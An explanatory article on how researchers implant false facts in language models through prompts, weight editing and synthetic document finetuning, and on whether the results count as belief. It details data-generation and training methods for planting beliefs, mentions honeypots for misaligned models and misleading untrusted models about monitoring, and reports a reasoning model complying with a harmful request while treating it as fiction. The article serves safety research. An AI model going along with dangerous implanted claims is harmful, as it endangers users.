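# When an implanted fact counts as a language model's belief

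## How a fact is implanted in a language model

An implanted fact is a claim, usually false, that researchers have tried to make a language model treat as true. Most cakes, for example, bake at about 350°F, and language models ordinarily give that temperature. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) further trained one such model, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, on tens of thousands of machine-written documents in which professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F. The documents also wrongly recommended frozen butter, a quarter cup of vanilla extract, and olive oil, vinegar and boiling water in the batter. After this training, the model recommended 450°F when asked about cakes. It also used the figure in tasks only indirectly related to baking temperature, such as roughly estimating what bakeries spend on equipment maintenance.

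Whether the model now believes that cakes bake at 450°F, or has only learned to say so, depends partly on how the fact was implanted.

### What researchers can change

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers first set the weights in pretraining, when the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. Most of what the model can state about the world comes from this stage. The text ends at a date called the knowledge cutoff, and the model has no information about later events unless someone supplies it. Finetuning is any further, smaller round of training on selected material. Developers use it to turn a pretrained model into a chat assistant, and researchers can finetune the assistant again for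 their own purposes.

Once training stops, the weights stay fixed. The input changes from one conversation to the next, and so do the activations, the intermediate numbers that each layer of the network computes while processing the input. The input may include a system prompt, which is text that whoever runs the model places before the conversation.

A false fact can therefore enter through the input, through a direct change to a few weights, or through further training.

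### Prompting

The easiest way is to put the fact in the system prompt, without changing the weights. To test this method fairly, Slocum and colleagues had another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, write 20 system prompts for each fact, each as convincing as possible. They kept whichever prompt worked best on a test in which the model reads a true and a false account side by side and decides between them. Pasting a full description of the false world into the prompt worked less well.

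Models tend to mention when a fact came from their prompt. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) found that when an ordinary model, Qwen3-8B, goes along with a false fact in its system prompt, its answers almost always cite the prompt as the source. To address this, they combine prompting with training. They finetune a single model on documents about thousands of different facts, placing each document's fact before it in a marked slot of the prompt. They hope the finished model will treat anything in that slot as something it already knew.

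### Mechanistic editing

Mechanistic editing changes selected weights directly so that the model links a subject to a new object. In the cake case the subject is the optimal temperature for baking a cake, the old object is 350°F and the new one is 450°F. Slocum and colleagues used AlphaEdit, which they regarded as the state of the art among such methods. It proceeds in three steps:

1. A search procedure called causal tracing finds a layer of the network that holds the existing association.
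2. The method records the activations at that layer for the subject, the old object and the new object.
3. It computes a small change Δ to one weight matrix *W* in that layer.

The third step treats *W* as a lookup table. The activation for the subject, *k*, is the key, and the product *Wk* is the value stored under it. The edit adds Δ to *W* to bring (*W* + Δ)*k* close to *v*, the value that stands for 450°F. Many changes would do this, but most would also disturb unrelated knowledge. AlphaEdit therefore collects activations from 20,000 samples of Wikipedia text in a matrix *K*₀ and allows only changes for which Δ*K*₀ = 0. Then (*W* + Δ)*K*₀ = *WK*₀, so the layer's output on that text stays the same.

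This works well for a fact that fits in one short sentence, but badly for a story. One of the false facts in *Believe It or Not* is that Kansas voters in 2022 approved, by 52% to 48%, an amendment removing abortion rights from the state constitution. They actually rejected it. To implant the false version with AlphaEdit, the researchers had to cut the story into single-sentence edits. An edit as brief as "the amendment passed by 52%-48%" does not identify the amendment, and the model cannot connect it with the rest of the story. If the sentence is longer, the edit attaches the new object to other words as well as to the subject, because AlphaEdit reads the key from the activation at the subject's last token, which also carries information about every word before it. Generating many more rewordings of each claim did not consistently improve the results.

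### Synthetic document finetuning

The third method, synthetic document finetuning (SDF), trains the model further on machine-written documents, all written as if the chosen claim were true. *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Wang, Griffin and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure and a first set of tests. Slocum and colleagues based their version on that procedure.

Implanting a fact begins with a universe context, a detailed description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the fact is true. It includes background, supporting reasons and consequences. For the claim that financial traders unconsciously place orders at prices matching Fibonacci ratios, the universe context includes an invented discoverer named Dr. Elena Marconi, an invented analysis of 14 million trades, and a Swiss hedge fund that profits from the effect. These details make the claim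 more believable. They also settle questions that the claim alone leaves open, which keeps the documents consistent with one another. For example, if the implanted fact is that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, the universe context can specify whether the length of the Earth's year changes or something preserves it.

A language model next writes the documents in stages. In Wang and colleagues' version, it starts from a list of key facts that summarise the universe context. For each fact, it lists types of document that might mention it, such as textbooks, news articles or academic papers, then proposes specific ideas within each type, and finally writes the documents. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a run with 11 key facts, 75 document types per fact and 40 ideas per type, or 33,000 ideas in all, each the basis for one to ten documents.

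The documents are generated in stages to make them varied. Slocum and colleagues kept the corpus at 40,000 documents and changed the number of distinct prompts used to generate it, down to a single prompt that yielded only paraphrases of the universe context. Models trained on the paraphrases did about as well as models trained on the varied corpus when asked directly about the fact, but much worse on questions where the fact mattered only indirectly.

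After the documents are drafted, a model criticises and rewrites each one. Wang and colleagues at first reported that this revision greatly strengthened the implanted belief. They later discovered that, because of a bug, the model writing the first drafts had never received the universe context, so some drafts contradicted it and revision was correcting them. With the bug fixed, revision still helped, but less. Slocum and colleagues also found that one round of revision was useful, and that a second was pointless or slightly harmful. In their comparisons, the most helpful revisions made documents more consistent with the universe context and had them assert the claim more directly. Making documents more realistic helped much less, and it made no difference whether they cited famous people and institutions, invented ones or none.

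The finished documents average about 500 tokens, so 40,000 of them total about 20 million tokens. Generating them with Claude 3.5 Haiku cost around $80 per fact.

Training on these documents alone has an awkward side effect. The model starts to bring up the implanted fact where it has no business. One of the facts concerned Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, and a model trained on it might mention the drug to someone asking about careers in healthcare policy. Slocum and colleagues reduce this in two ways. They mix in an equal number of ordinary web pages, 40,000 in all, from a public collection called C4. They also put the same short tag at the head of every synthetic document and mask it, meaning that they leave it out of the quantity that training minimises. That quantity, the loss, is otherwise the one used in pretraining:

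loss = −Σ log *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁)

Here *p* is the probability that the model assigns to each token *xₜ* given the tokens before it, and the sum skips the tokens of the tag. The model learns to produce text about 450°F cakes when the tag comes first, without learning to produce the tag. The content of the documents still gets into the weights, but the tendency to mention it unprompted stays largely tied to the tag, which never appears in normal use. The two measures reduce stray mentions without eliminating them. However, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, reports in *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* that it dropped the tag, and in some experiments the web pages too, because its models had learned the facts but were not using them in the tests.

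The training uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to finetune large models with limited computing resources. LoRA freezes a weight matrix *W* and learns a correction *BA*, the product of a tall, narrow matrix and a short, wide one. Their shared inner dimension is called the rank, and Slocum and colleagues typically use 64. At that rank, a square matrix with 8,192 rows requires training about one million numbers instead of 67 million. Even a rank-1 correction can implant a fact, though it took ten passes through the documents, compared with one at rank 64.

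Llama 3.3 70B Instruct was already a chat assistant before this training, and the synthetic corpus contains articles and textbook passages but no conversations in which an assistant affirms the fact. The assistant still recommends 450°F in conversation, which is some reason to think that SDF does more than teach a set of replies.

### Four classes of fact

How well these methods work depends heavily on the fact being implanted. Slocum and colleagues sorted their facts into four classes by how hard they expected each one would be to implant, given what the model had already learned.

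| Class | Example of an implanted fact | What the model learned in pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| After the knowledge cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025 | Nothing that contradicts it |
| Before the knowledge cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022 | Reports of what really happened, but no basic knowledge that rules it out |
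| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge that conflicts with it on closer inspection |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science or history that plainly contradicts it |

The main experiments used 24 facts, nine of them egregious and five in each of the other three classes. The cake fact counts as egregious.

The classes are rules of thumb, and the researchers also looked for a measure that would predict success for a single fact. The untrained model's rating of a claim's plausibility from 1 to 10 predicted little. Its answers to questions with one true and one false option were a better predictor. The more probability it gave to the false answer, the more firmly SDF later implanted that answer. On most tests, this probability accounted for close to 60% of the variation between facts.

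### Why "does it believe this?" needs a criterion

Researchers implant facts mostly for safety work, for instance to build model organisms (models deliberately given a flaw so that others can study it) or to set up honeypots (situations in which a misaligned model would reveal its misalignment). Wang and colleagues also propose replacing a model's knowledge of dangerous subjects with falsehoods, and giving an untrusted model false information about how its developers monitor it.

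Many of these uses require more than the model repeating the fact on request. SDF implants facts more deeply than the other two methods do, but even after SDF a model may use a fact in one setting and reject it in another. The clearest case is the gravity example. Slocum and colleagues found that a model trained on the inverse cube law applies it when solving physics problems but can correctly identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that asserts it. Wang and colleagues had found similar behaviour in a different model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which used the cubic law in its calculations but chose the true law when given descriptions of both.

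An evaluator who only set physics problems would report that the implantation had worked, while one who only asked for criticism would report that it had failed. Neither would have made a measurement error. More tests of the same two kinds would not settle their disagreement, because they first need to agree on what it takes for a model to believe something.

There are three criteria for whether a model believes a claim. Wang and colleagues use the behavioural criterion, under which a model believes a claim if it consistently answers and acts in line with it. The dispositional criterion is stricter. It requires that the model would respond as a believer does across a wide range of actual and possible circumstances, including ones nobody has tried. Under the interpretationist criterion, a model believes a claim if attributing that belief to it is part of the best overall account of its behaviour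 as roughly rational. Researchers can also gather representational evidence from the model's activations to find out whether the model internally marks the claim as true. They often do this with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property such as truth from the activations.

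## Belief as answering in line with the fact

Wang and colleagues state the behavioural criterion in a footnote to their April 2025 post on SDF on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog. Further on, they restate the consistency requirement more loosely, as behaving consistently with the fact "in a wide range of contexts", and add that it remains uncertain whether language models have beliefs in a meaningful sense.

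The criterion is easy to apply because evaluators need only the model's answers and actions, and can leave open what a belief is. But it does not specify how many contexts make a wide range or how many lapses consistency allows, so in practice the choice of tests determines whether a model counts as believing something.

### The four measures

Wang and colleagues write universe contexts in pairs, one for the implanted fact and one for the true version it is meant to replace. They automatically generate four kinds of question from each pair (MCQ stands for multiple-choice question).

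| Measure | What the model has to do | What counts towards belief |
|---|---|---|
| MCQ Knowledge | Answer a factual question with four options, which may not include the true answer | It picks the option that fits the implanted fact |
| MCQ Distinguish | Answer a multiple-choice question that offers both the true and the false version | It picks the false version |
| Open-Ended Belief | Answer an open question about the topic | A second model, acting as judge, finds the answer closer to the false version |
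| Generative Distinguish | Read both universe contexts and reason about which is more likely to be true | It decides for the false one |

MCQ Knowledge is the easiest test to pass. If a question about baking cakes offers only 450°F, 500°F, 550°F and 600°F, a model that has learned the right temperature will probably still choose 450°F, because it is the closest to it. Models can also infer the expected answer from the phrasing, and even untrained models scored above the 25% that random choice would give.

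Generative Distinguish is the hardest test, because it tells the model that one of the two accounts is fake and lets it reason. Wang and colleagues expect both conditions to hold in realistic use. A model working on a long task may come across evidence for the true version, think about it, and drop the implanted fact.

### Results by class of fact

The main experiments used Claude 3.5 Haiku and twelve implanted facts, four in each of three classes. One fact from after the knowledge cutoff was that President Trump had announced a $5 billion AI project called Gateway (the real one was Stargate, at $500 billion). One from before the cutoff was that a Delaware judge had upheld Elon Musk's $56 billion pay package from Tesla (she had struck it down). One of the egregious facts was that the results of mathematical expressions depend on geographic location.

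In all three classes, training moved the model's multiple-choice and open answers towards the implanted fact. Scores on Generative Distinguish fell steadily as the facts became less plausible, and for egregious facts the model often identified the true account when shown both. Wang and colleagues concluded that SDF can implant all but the most implausible facts. When they repeated the egregious cases on three Claude models of increasing capability, overall belief stayed roughly constant.

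Two details inflate some of these scores. The true events after the cutoff were surprising, so even an untrained model often preferred the false version on MCQ Distinguish. On open questions about news events, the trained model declined to answer about 20% of the time and the untrained one about 50%, because they took the event to be later than their cutoff. Wang and colleagues left these refusals out of the scores, as Slocum and colleagues later did. A model that refuses 20% of questions and affirms the fact in the rest therefore scores 100% rather than 80%.

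Wang and colleagues also tested a model that had not been finetuned, with the false universe context in its system prompt. It did as well as the finetuned model or better on plausible facts, but much worse on egregious ones. The result on plausible facts should raise doubts about the measures, since few people would say that a model believes whatever its prompt asserts.

### The stress tests

To check whether the finetuned models really believed the facts, Wang and colleagues put them under several kinds of pressure:

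- **A warning.** They told the model that it had just been finetuned on something false and should reason from first principles. This lowered Generative Distinguish only slightly. Telling it that it had learned something true raised the score.
- **The true account.** They put the universe context for the true version in the system prompt. The model's choices on MCQ Distinguish flipped to the truth, but its scores on Open-Ended Belief and Generative Distinguish fell much less.
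- **Other languages.** They translated the questions into several languages and got roughly the same results.
- **Unrelated training.** They finetuned the model again, this time on worked mathematics, and the implanted fact survived.

These results suggest that SDF does more than attach a stock reply to a few English phrases. Slocum and colleagues later added harder tests, including debates with an opposing model and tasks that involve the fact only indirectly. But all of the stress tests score a model by whether its answers match the fact, and a model can give matching answers for more than one reason.

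### A model told to pretend

A researcher outside the team repeated the experiment with a new false fact, that honey spoils quickly because of its high sugar content. Sugar helps to preserve honey by drawing water out of bacteria. The researcher trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct for three passes over 10,000 synthetic documents, then tested the trained and untrained models on about 50 questions for each measure. The untrained model scored close to 0% on nearly all the measures. The trained model scored between 48% and 78%, not far from what Wang and colleagues' figures suggest for an egregious fact and that amount of training.

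The researcher next put the honey fact in the untrained model's system prompt, and the model did poorly on every measure except MCQ Knowledge. The researcher then added worked examples to the prompt, each with another false fact, a question, and an answer in line with that fact. A single example made the results slightly worse. Ten examples based on common misconceptions, such as that the Great Wall of China is visible from space, raised the Open-Ended Belief score considerably. With ten blatant falsehoods instead, such as that the Pacific Ocean is smaller than Lake Superior, the prompted model beat the finetuned one on all four measures.

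The blatant examples presumably worked better because they made it clear that the model was supposed to play along. So the researcher dropped the examples and wrote a new system prompt that told the model to pretend the false fact was true and to answer every question as if it were. The model scored 100% on all four measures, and still scored 100% or very nearly when the researcher added the warning about false training or the true account from Wang and colleagues' stress tests.

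This model probably did not believe that honey spoils quickly. The same weights gave the right answer almost every time without the prompt, and the prompt described the claim as false. Yet the prompted model scored higher on these measures than the model trained with SDF.

### Does the pretence discredit the measures?

One reply is that the researcher misused the test. A pregnancy test is good even though someone could get a false positive by adding synthetic hormones to the sample. Similarly, models usually answer straight questions with what they take to be true, and the four measures may work well as long as nobody has asked the model to pretend. The researcher accepted this for models that nobody has tampered with.

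The reply is weaker when the measures are used to judge methods of implanting facts, which is where they matter most, because a method may unintentionally lead a model to pretend. A model can treat a flat, implausible statement in its system prompt as a request to play along. Sutradhar and Roger guard against this by counting an answer towards belief only if it follows the fact and never cites the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the ordinary model met this standard 9% of the time. After training on ten thousand facts, it did so 86% of the time, even though the questions concerned facts it had not seen in training.

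The rule works only if the model hasn't been trained to satisfy it. Sutradhar and Roger later rewarded the model for using the fact without mentioning the prompt, and they warn that this could teach it to stop mentioning the prompt without changing how much it believes the fact.

SDF puts nothing in the prompt for the model to cite, and its documents don't ask the model to pretend. The behavioural criterion also requires consistency across a wide range of contexts. The pretending model matches the honey fact only while the instruction is in place, whereas a finetuned model carries the implanted fact into every conversation. The definition therefore doesn't count the pretending model as believing the honey fact, but the four measures can't rule it out because they were all taken with the prompt in place. The definition would still wrongly attribute belief to a model whose training had taught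 it to pretend all the time.

SDF can produce something close to that. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona* describes an experiment in which synthetic documents taught the model that "Qwen3" holds a certain false belief, such as that lipoic acid is not a cofactor of a particular enzyme. The documents also stated plainly that the belief is false. When the system prompt told the model that it was Qwen3, it often answered as if the false claim were true. It did so even more often when told to role-play Qwen3, and less often when told that it was Claude or given no system prompt. The model had learned that the claim was false but affirmed it anyway, apparently because its character would. Training on documents can therefore make a model answer as if it believed a claim that it does not believe. Even "You are Qwen3" may have acted as an instruction to role-play, though, so the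 experiment does not show that ordinary SDF works through role-play.

### Role-play as a rival explanation

Role-play here means acting as if a claim were true because the context seems to call for it. It is a serious alternative to belief as an explanation of a model's answers, because playing characters may be a large part of what language models do. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that models learn to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that later training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, someone who talks to a chat model is talking to something like a character in a story.

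If the Assistant is a character the model plays, then everything it appears to know is a character's knowledge, so this can't be an objection to implanted beliefs in particular. An implanted fact should instead be judged by whether the Assistant uses it as it uses its other knowledge or has adopted it only for a particular context.

The difference can show up when someone objects. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, finetuned Llama 3.3 70B to play 15 characters from the past, using 300 in-character answers for each. After training, the model answered in character 98% of the time when asked about its name, era and occupation. They then had it assert false claims that each character would have accepted, such as, for Darwin, that light travels through a "luminiferous aether". When they replied that many experts disagree, the model stood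 by the claim only 14.2% of the time. It often took the claim back while still speaking as the character.

Judged only by its fluent first answers, the model would have seemed to hold beliefs that it gave up at the first objection. But a model that stands firm may still be role-playing. After more thorough training, on a written account of the character's outlook and on self-descriptions in the character's voice, the model defended such claims 62% of the time. Someone who instructs the model to pretend could also instruct it never to concede.

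The honey experiment therefore shows that answers matching the fact are not enough for belief, on these four measures or on any others where a model could be instructed to pretend. Belief also depends on why the answers match. Matching answers are still evidence of belief, and fairly good evidence when an evaluator has some reason beyond the high score itself to think that neither the prompt nor the training is making the model pretend.

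### Harm as a test for pretence

The honey experiment's researcher also looked for a test that a model would fail if it were only pretending to believe the fact. The test would check whether the model acts on the fact even when this conflicts with another of its goals, such as avoiding harm to users, which chat models learn in training. A model that is pretending should stop when the pretence would get someone hurt, whereas a model that believes the fact would see no harm in acting on it.

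The implanted fact in this test was that bleach is an effective sports drink because it replaces electrolytes lost in sweat. The researcher again trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on 10,000 documents for three passes, then posed as users who clearly intended to drink undiluted bleach. The danger had to be obvious, because the model would still pretend the claim was true if the bleach was diluted or the user's plan was vague.

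The finetuned model should have scored high and the others low. But no method scored above about 20%, and the model instructed to pretend scored highest.

There are several possible explanations. The test might be impossible to pass, but the researcher doubted this because Llama readily recommends Gatorade, which it does classify as a sports drink. SDF might not produce real belief. The researcher's main guess was that so absurd a claim needed more training. Wang and colleagues' highest scores on the same model came from four passes through 40,000 documents.

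Another researcher, who had experience with SDF, suspected that the documents were at fault. The bleach model had also scored very low on Open-Ended Belief and Generative Distinguish, so it had apparently not learned the fact. The model that wrote the documents may have partly refused the task, leaving the claim out of some documents and contradicting it in others. Possible remedies are to filter the documents or to choose a fact that is harmless by itself and dangerous only in combination with something else. For example, a model could learn that uranium is lighter than air and then advise someone who plans to jump off a building on a uranium surfboard.

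Given those low scores, the bleach result is little evidence about whether SDF produces belief. It is more informative about the test, because a model that was openly pretending scored highest.

Other evidence on the test is mixed. In the Qwen3 experiments, the model adopted its character's supposed mistakes much less when they would endanger the user, as the test assumes, although the harmful claims may also have been less plausible. The model hardly ever went along with the claim that eating laundry detergent pods is safe, except when its prompt explicitly told it to role-play Qwen3. The bleach researcher saw something similar in R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which complied with a harmful request while writing in its reasoning that the setting was fictional. Acting on a fact despite the harm is therefore some evidence of belief, but models sometimes do it in role-play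 too.

### What a failed test shows

A model can also fail these tests for reasons unrelated to whether it believes the fact, most simply by refusing to answer. In another of the Qwen3 experiments, the model learned true facts about 2025 along with the information that Qwen3's knowledge ends in October 2024. Afterwards it still declined some questions about those facts, saying they fell after its cutoff. It did so 5% of the time when the prompt called it Qwen3, 17% when the prompt told it to role-play Qwen3, and never without a system prompt. The model had the knowledge, but the prompt affected whether it would use it. For the same reason, counting refusals in Wang and colleagues' results as disbelief would be a mistake. Leaving them out is reasonable when measuring which version the model favours, but not when measuring how often it will act on the fact.

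Caution can have the same effect. A model might accept that bleach restores electrolytes and still refuse to recommend drinking it, because its safety training discourages such advice.

A model that withdraws a statement under challenge may still have believed it. Sturgeon and colleagues ran their challenge on true statements that the characters would also have accepted, and the model stood by those only 64.9% of the time, but we would not conclude that it had never believed the ones it withdrew. To count as a belief, an implanted fact should only have to hold up about as well as comparable true ones. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) makes the related point that researchers test for a belief implanted by SDF in essentially the same way as for any other belief, and that how much a belief varies with context probably depends more on its content than on where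 it came from.

Some failures are evidence against belief. When the gravity model reads both accounts and picks the inverse square law, neither refusal nor caution can explain the answer. The model has kept the true law and can find it when prompted to compare. By the behavioural criterion, it does not believe the cubic law, because it does not consistently act in line with it. But the same model applies the cubic law to physics problems. Wang and colleagues found a similar inconsistency in a honeypot test, where a model acted on an implanted claim about code review that it almost always rejected on Generative Distinguish. A low score on that measure is a poor guide to what a model will do when it isn't shown the true and false versions together.

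## Belief as a stable set of dispositions

Dispositionalism, a family of theories in the philosophy of mind, identifies a belief with a pattern in what someone would do. A disposition is a tendency that a thing has even when nothing triggers it. Salt in a packet is soluble because it would dissolve in water. On this view, whether a model believes that cakes bake at 450°F depends on what it would do in many situations, most of which no evaluator will set up.

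### What dispositionalists hold

The best-known early statement of the view is in Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949). *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (Schwitzgebel, 2002) quotes Ryle's example of someone who believes that the ice is dangerously thin. This person tells others that it is thin, objects when they deny it, draws conclusions from it, skates warily, shudders, and imagines possible disasters. Ryle counted all of this, including the feelings, as part of believing.

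Robert Stalnaker's *Inquiry* (1984) defines belief and desire together. According to his formulation, which *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) quotes, people believe P if they tend to act in ways that would get them what they want if P and their other beliefs were true. A baker who believes cakes should bake at 450°F will tend to set the oven to 450°F if she wants a good cake, and to a different temperature if she wants to ruin it. An action is therefore evidence of a belief only given some assumption about what the agent wants.

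Schwitzgebel compares believing something to having a character trait. To be hot-tempered is just to be disposed to get angry at small provocations, to cool off slowly, and so on. He calls such a cluster of dispositions a dispositional stereotype and thinks every belief has one. The stereotype for believing that there is beer in the fridge includes saying so when asked, looking there when one wants a beer, concluding that there is beer in the house, and feeling surprised if the fridge turns out to be empty. These dispositions can be behavioural, cognitive (such as drawing conclusions), or phenomenal (dispositions to have conscious experiences). To believe something is to match its stereotype "to an appropriate degree and in appropriate respects". No single disposition is necessary or sufficient. The more of them someone has, and the more central those are to the stereotype, the more appropriate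 it is to say that the person has the belief.

### Untried circumstances and excuses

The dispositional view differs from the behavioural criterion in two ways. First, it covers circumstances that never arise. The model told to pretend that honey spoils would have answered correctly without the instruction, and a dispositionalist counts this against the claim that it believes honey spoils, even if nobody ever removes the instruction.

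Second, dispositions hold only if other things are equal. Schwitzgebel imagines a man, Joe, who has beer in his fridge but won't admit it to a thirsty guest because he is stingy. Joe's silence doesn't count against his believing that the beer is there, and neither would staying silent to avoid setting off a bomb. Schwitzgebel calls such lapses excused, and they don't weaken the case for belief at all.

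He gives no rule for recognising an excuse, and doubts that there is one, but he suggests considering how wide a range of circumstances would lead to further lapses, and how important those circumstances are. An excused lapse is usually followed by few others. When the guest leaves, Joe will go to the fridge for a beer. If Joe had denied having beer with no motive to lie and no misunderstanding, we would expect him to act in other ways, too, as if there were none.

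The same reasoning applies to models. If a model declines to discuss an event because its prompt gives an earlier knowledge cutoff, the refusal is excusable, since the model discusses the event once the prompt changes. There is no such excuse when a model drops an implanted fact whenever it has to reason about the subject.

An evaluator who excuses every failure can attribute any belief to any model. To guard against this, the evaluator can remove whatever supposedly caused the failure and check whether the behaviour returns. This is much easier with a model than with a person, because a model can answer the same question again with no memory of the first attempt.

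### Dispositions without experience

We can meaningfully ask what a language model would do in an untried situation, because its fixed weights determine the probability of each possible next token for any input. These probabilities amount to dispositions under Schwitzgebel's definition, which requires only that a thing be likely to respond in a certain way.

A model's behavioural dispositions include answering questions, writing code and choosing which tool to use. Its cognitive dispositions include drawing conclusions from a fact, which evaluators can partly observe in the reasoning the model writes before answering. Unlike the other two kinds, phenomenal dispositions require experience, and nobody has established whether language models have any.

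Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini call a theory wide if it includes phenomenal dispositions and narrow if it doesn't. They conclude that on all viable narrow theories, some AI systems have beliefs. Schwitzgebel's theory is wide, so on their reading a system without experience could at most be a borderline believer. But this would apply equally to everything the model knows. If Llama has no experiences, it feels no surprise about the capital of France or about the implanted facts on cakes. We can therefore leave experience out and still compare implanted facts with ordinary ones, though doing so limits what a dispositionalist can say about pretence.

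Stalnaker's version also needs something to stand in for the model's desires. Evaluators usually assume that the model is trying to do what the user asked. Under that assumption, a recipe with 450°F in it is evidence of belief, but it would not be if the model were trying to play along with a fiction.

On a narrow theory, it doesn't matter where the fact is stored. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that when an agent is built from a language model and a written memory, a sentence in the memory can be a belief because the surrounding program makes the agent plan and act on it. The model also reads its system prompt, so a false statement there might count as a belief too, if it gives the model the right dispositions.

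### Using the fact when nobody asks about it

Slocum and colleagues' tests of generality and robustness work well as a sample of a dispositional profile, although they did not present their experiments as a test of dispositionalism. They compared four versions of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct: the original model, one with the false fact in its system prompt, one changed by mechanistic editing, and one trained by SDF. They implanted each of the 24 facts separately. They used Claude 4 Sonnet to classify each response as closer to the false account or the true one, and discarded the responses it classified as ambiguous.

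Three tests measured generality:

- **Downstream tasks.** The model does a practical job in which the fact matters, such as writing code for a smart oven.
- **Causal implications.** The model answers a question about a consequence of the fact, without any mention of the fact itself. For cakes, one question concerned heat safety in commercial bakery kitchens.
- **Fermi estimates.** The model makes a rough calculation whose result would depend on the fact, as in the estimate of bakeries' maintenance costs.

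On downstream tasks, the prompted and SDF models used the implanted facts at a high rate in every class except the egregious one. They also used the facts in the more indirect reasoning of the other two tests, where the cubic law of gravity even affected their estimates of the chance of finding planets around other stars. The edited models largely failed all three tests. The original model also scored high on events after its knowledge cutoff, as an untrained model had in Wang and colleagues' tests.

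The published examples concern the claim that traders unconsciously favour prices at Fibonacci ratios. When asked to repair a trading algorithm, the SDF model built the supposed effect into the code and cited Dr. Marconi, an invented researcher. When asked whether a finance degree should require psychology and neuroscience, it recommended them, partly because of her research. The prompted model did much the same in both cases. The edited model used Fibonacci levels in an ordinary trading tool but never mentioned the invented discovery.

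In the Fermi example, the models estimated the annual tuition revenue of graduate programmes combining psychology and quantitative finance in the north-eastern United States. The SDF model estimated about $66 million, including some research income that it had added. The prompted model mentioned the Fibonacci effect but estimated $23 million, almost the same as the edited model, which hadn't used the fact at all. These are single answers, so the difference in the totals may be chance. But they show that a model can mention a fact in its reasoning without the fact having much effect on the result.

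The judge's instructions also affect what the scores mean. On causal questions, an answer that mentions neither the true nor the false version of the fact generally counts as fitting the true one, because a model that had never learned the false fact would have no reason to mention it. On Fermi estimates, the judge treats such an answer as ambiguous, and it is excluded from the score. On downstream tasks, the judge must default to "ambiguous" unless the response contains specific details that the task couldn't have suggested. The causal score is therefore closer to how often the model uses the false fact at all, while the other two measure how often it uses the false version among responses that clearly use one version.

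### Keeping the fact under challenge

Slocum and colleagues tested robustness by pressuring the models in three main ways, using open questions about the fact and the same judge.

| Test | Prompted model | SDF model |
|---|---|---|
| A warning that the model was just finetuned on something false and should answer from first principles | Drops the fact much more often | Drops it only slightly more often |
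| A request to find what is false in a text that asserts the fact | Often rejects the fact | Usually misses the falsehood, except with the least plausible facts |
| A four-turn debate with Claude 4 Sonnet, which argues against the fact | Often gives the fact up | Keeps it in most classes, but struggles with some egregious facts |

The edited models, which had little to lose, did badly here too.

The answers about the Kansas abortion vote show how the two models differed. After the warning, the SDF model repeated that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%, while the prompted model said that voters had rejected it. In the critique test, the prompted model also gave the true share of votes against, 59%. In the debate, the SDF model explained its account with details from the universe context, such as high turnout in rural counties. The prompted model eventually apologised and called its account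 "problematic", but never clearly said that the amendment had failed.

Models critiquing a text found more of its falsehoods when told that another model had written it than when told that they had written it themselves.

Several further tests had little effect on the SDF models. Surrounding a question with up to ten distracting clauses didn't weaken the implanted fact. Translating the questions didn't either, which matches Wang and colleagues' results, but the prompted models also passed that test. When the researchers pointed out that an implanted fact conflicted with something else the model had learned, the model usually kept both, often with a vague statement that the matter required "a nuanced understanding". Slocum and colleagues also trained some models on 40,000 paraphrases of Wang and colleagues' post about SDF before implanting the facts, and implanting them worked just as well.

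The warning may be a less demanding test than it looks. The prompted model has the suspicious claim in its input. The SDF model has to work out which of the many things it learned in training is false, and models trained with the masked tag almost never could when asked directly. A general warning gives such a model no particular reason to doubt what it learned about Kansas. For a dispositionalist, keeping the fact despite the warning still counts towards belief, since people can't pick out their own false beliefs either, but it is weaker evidence than keeping the fact after someone has named it and argued against it.

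### Thinking for longer

A model might also hold on to an implanted fact only because it answers too quickly to notice the problem. Slocum and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before it answers, and six facts, two each from the egregious, subtle and before-cutoff classes. They lengthened its reasoning in four ways:

1. They asked for 0, 2, 10 or 30 steps of thought.
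2. They asked for increasingly rigorous analysis from first principles.
3. They told the model to think for a simulated length of time, from five seconds to a full working day.
4. They forced an exact number of reasoning tokens, cutting the model off or preventing it from stopping.

In every case they also told the model to think critically about how reliable its knowledge was and to look for contradictions.

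None of the four methods consistently reduced belief in the implanted facts. In one example, the model acknowledged that 350°F is common advice for cakes and still decided on 450°F. Models switched between the truth and the implanted falsehood partway through their reasoning in at most 10% of cases. When they did, they tended to move towards the truth if the implanted fact was egregiously false and towards the falsehood if it was more plausible.

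The experiment stopped at 1,200 tokens, or roughly 900 words, because the model only repeated itself beyond that, so it tests a fairly short piece of thinking. Slocum and colleagues also suggest that reasoning models may not have learned to question what they take to be true, and that later training could change this. If so, the result reflects how little these models examine any of their knowledge as much as how firmly they hold this fact. A dispositionalist can accept that, because most people don't re-examine their beliefs either when they use them, such as what they know about ovens when planning a cake.

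### Why prompted models fall short

Prompting and SDF perform about equally on tests of generality, but they differ clearly when the model is challenged. This difference matters under the dispositional criterion because the prompted model has only roughly half of a believer's dispositions. It uses the fact where it is relevant, but drops it in response to a warning, a request for criticism or an argument.

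These lapses are not limited enough to be excused. They occur under quite different kinds of challenge, and the true account replaces the false one almost at once. Without the prompt, the rest of the dispositional profile would disappear too.

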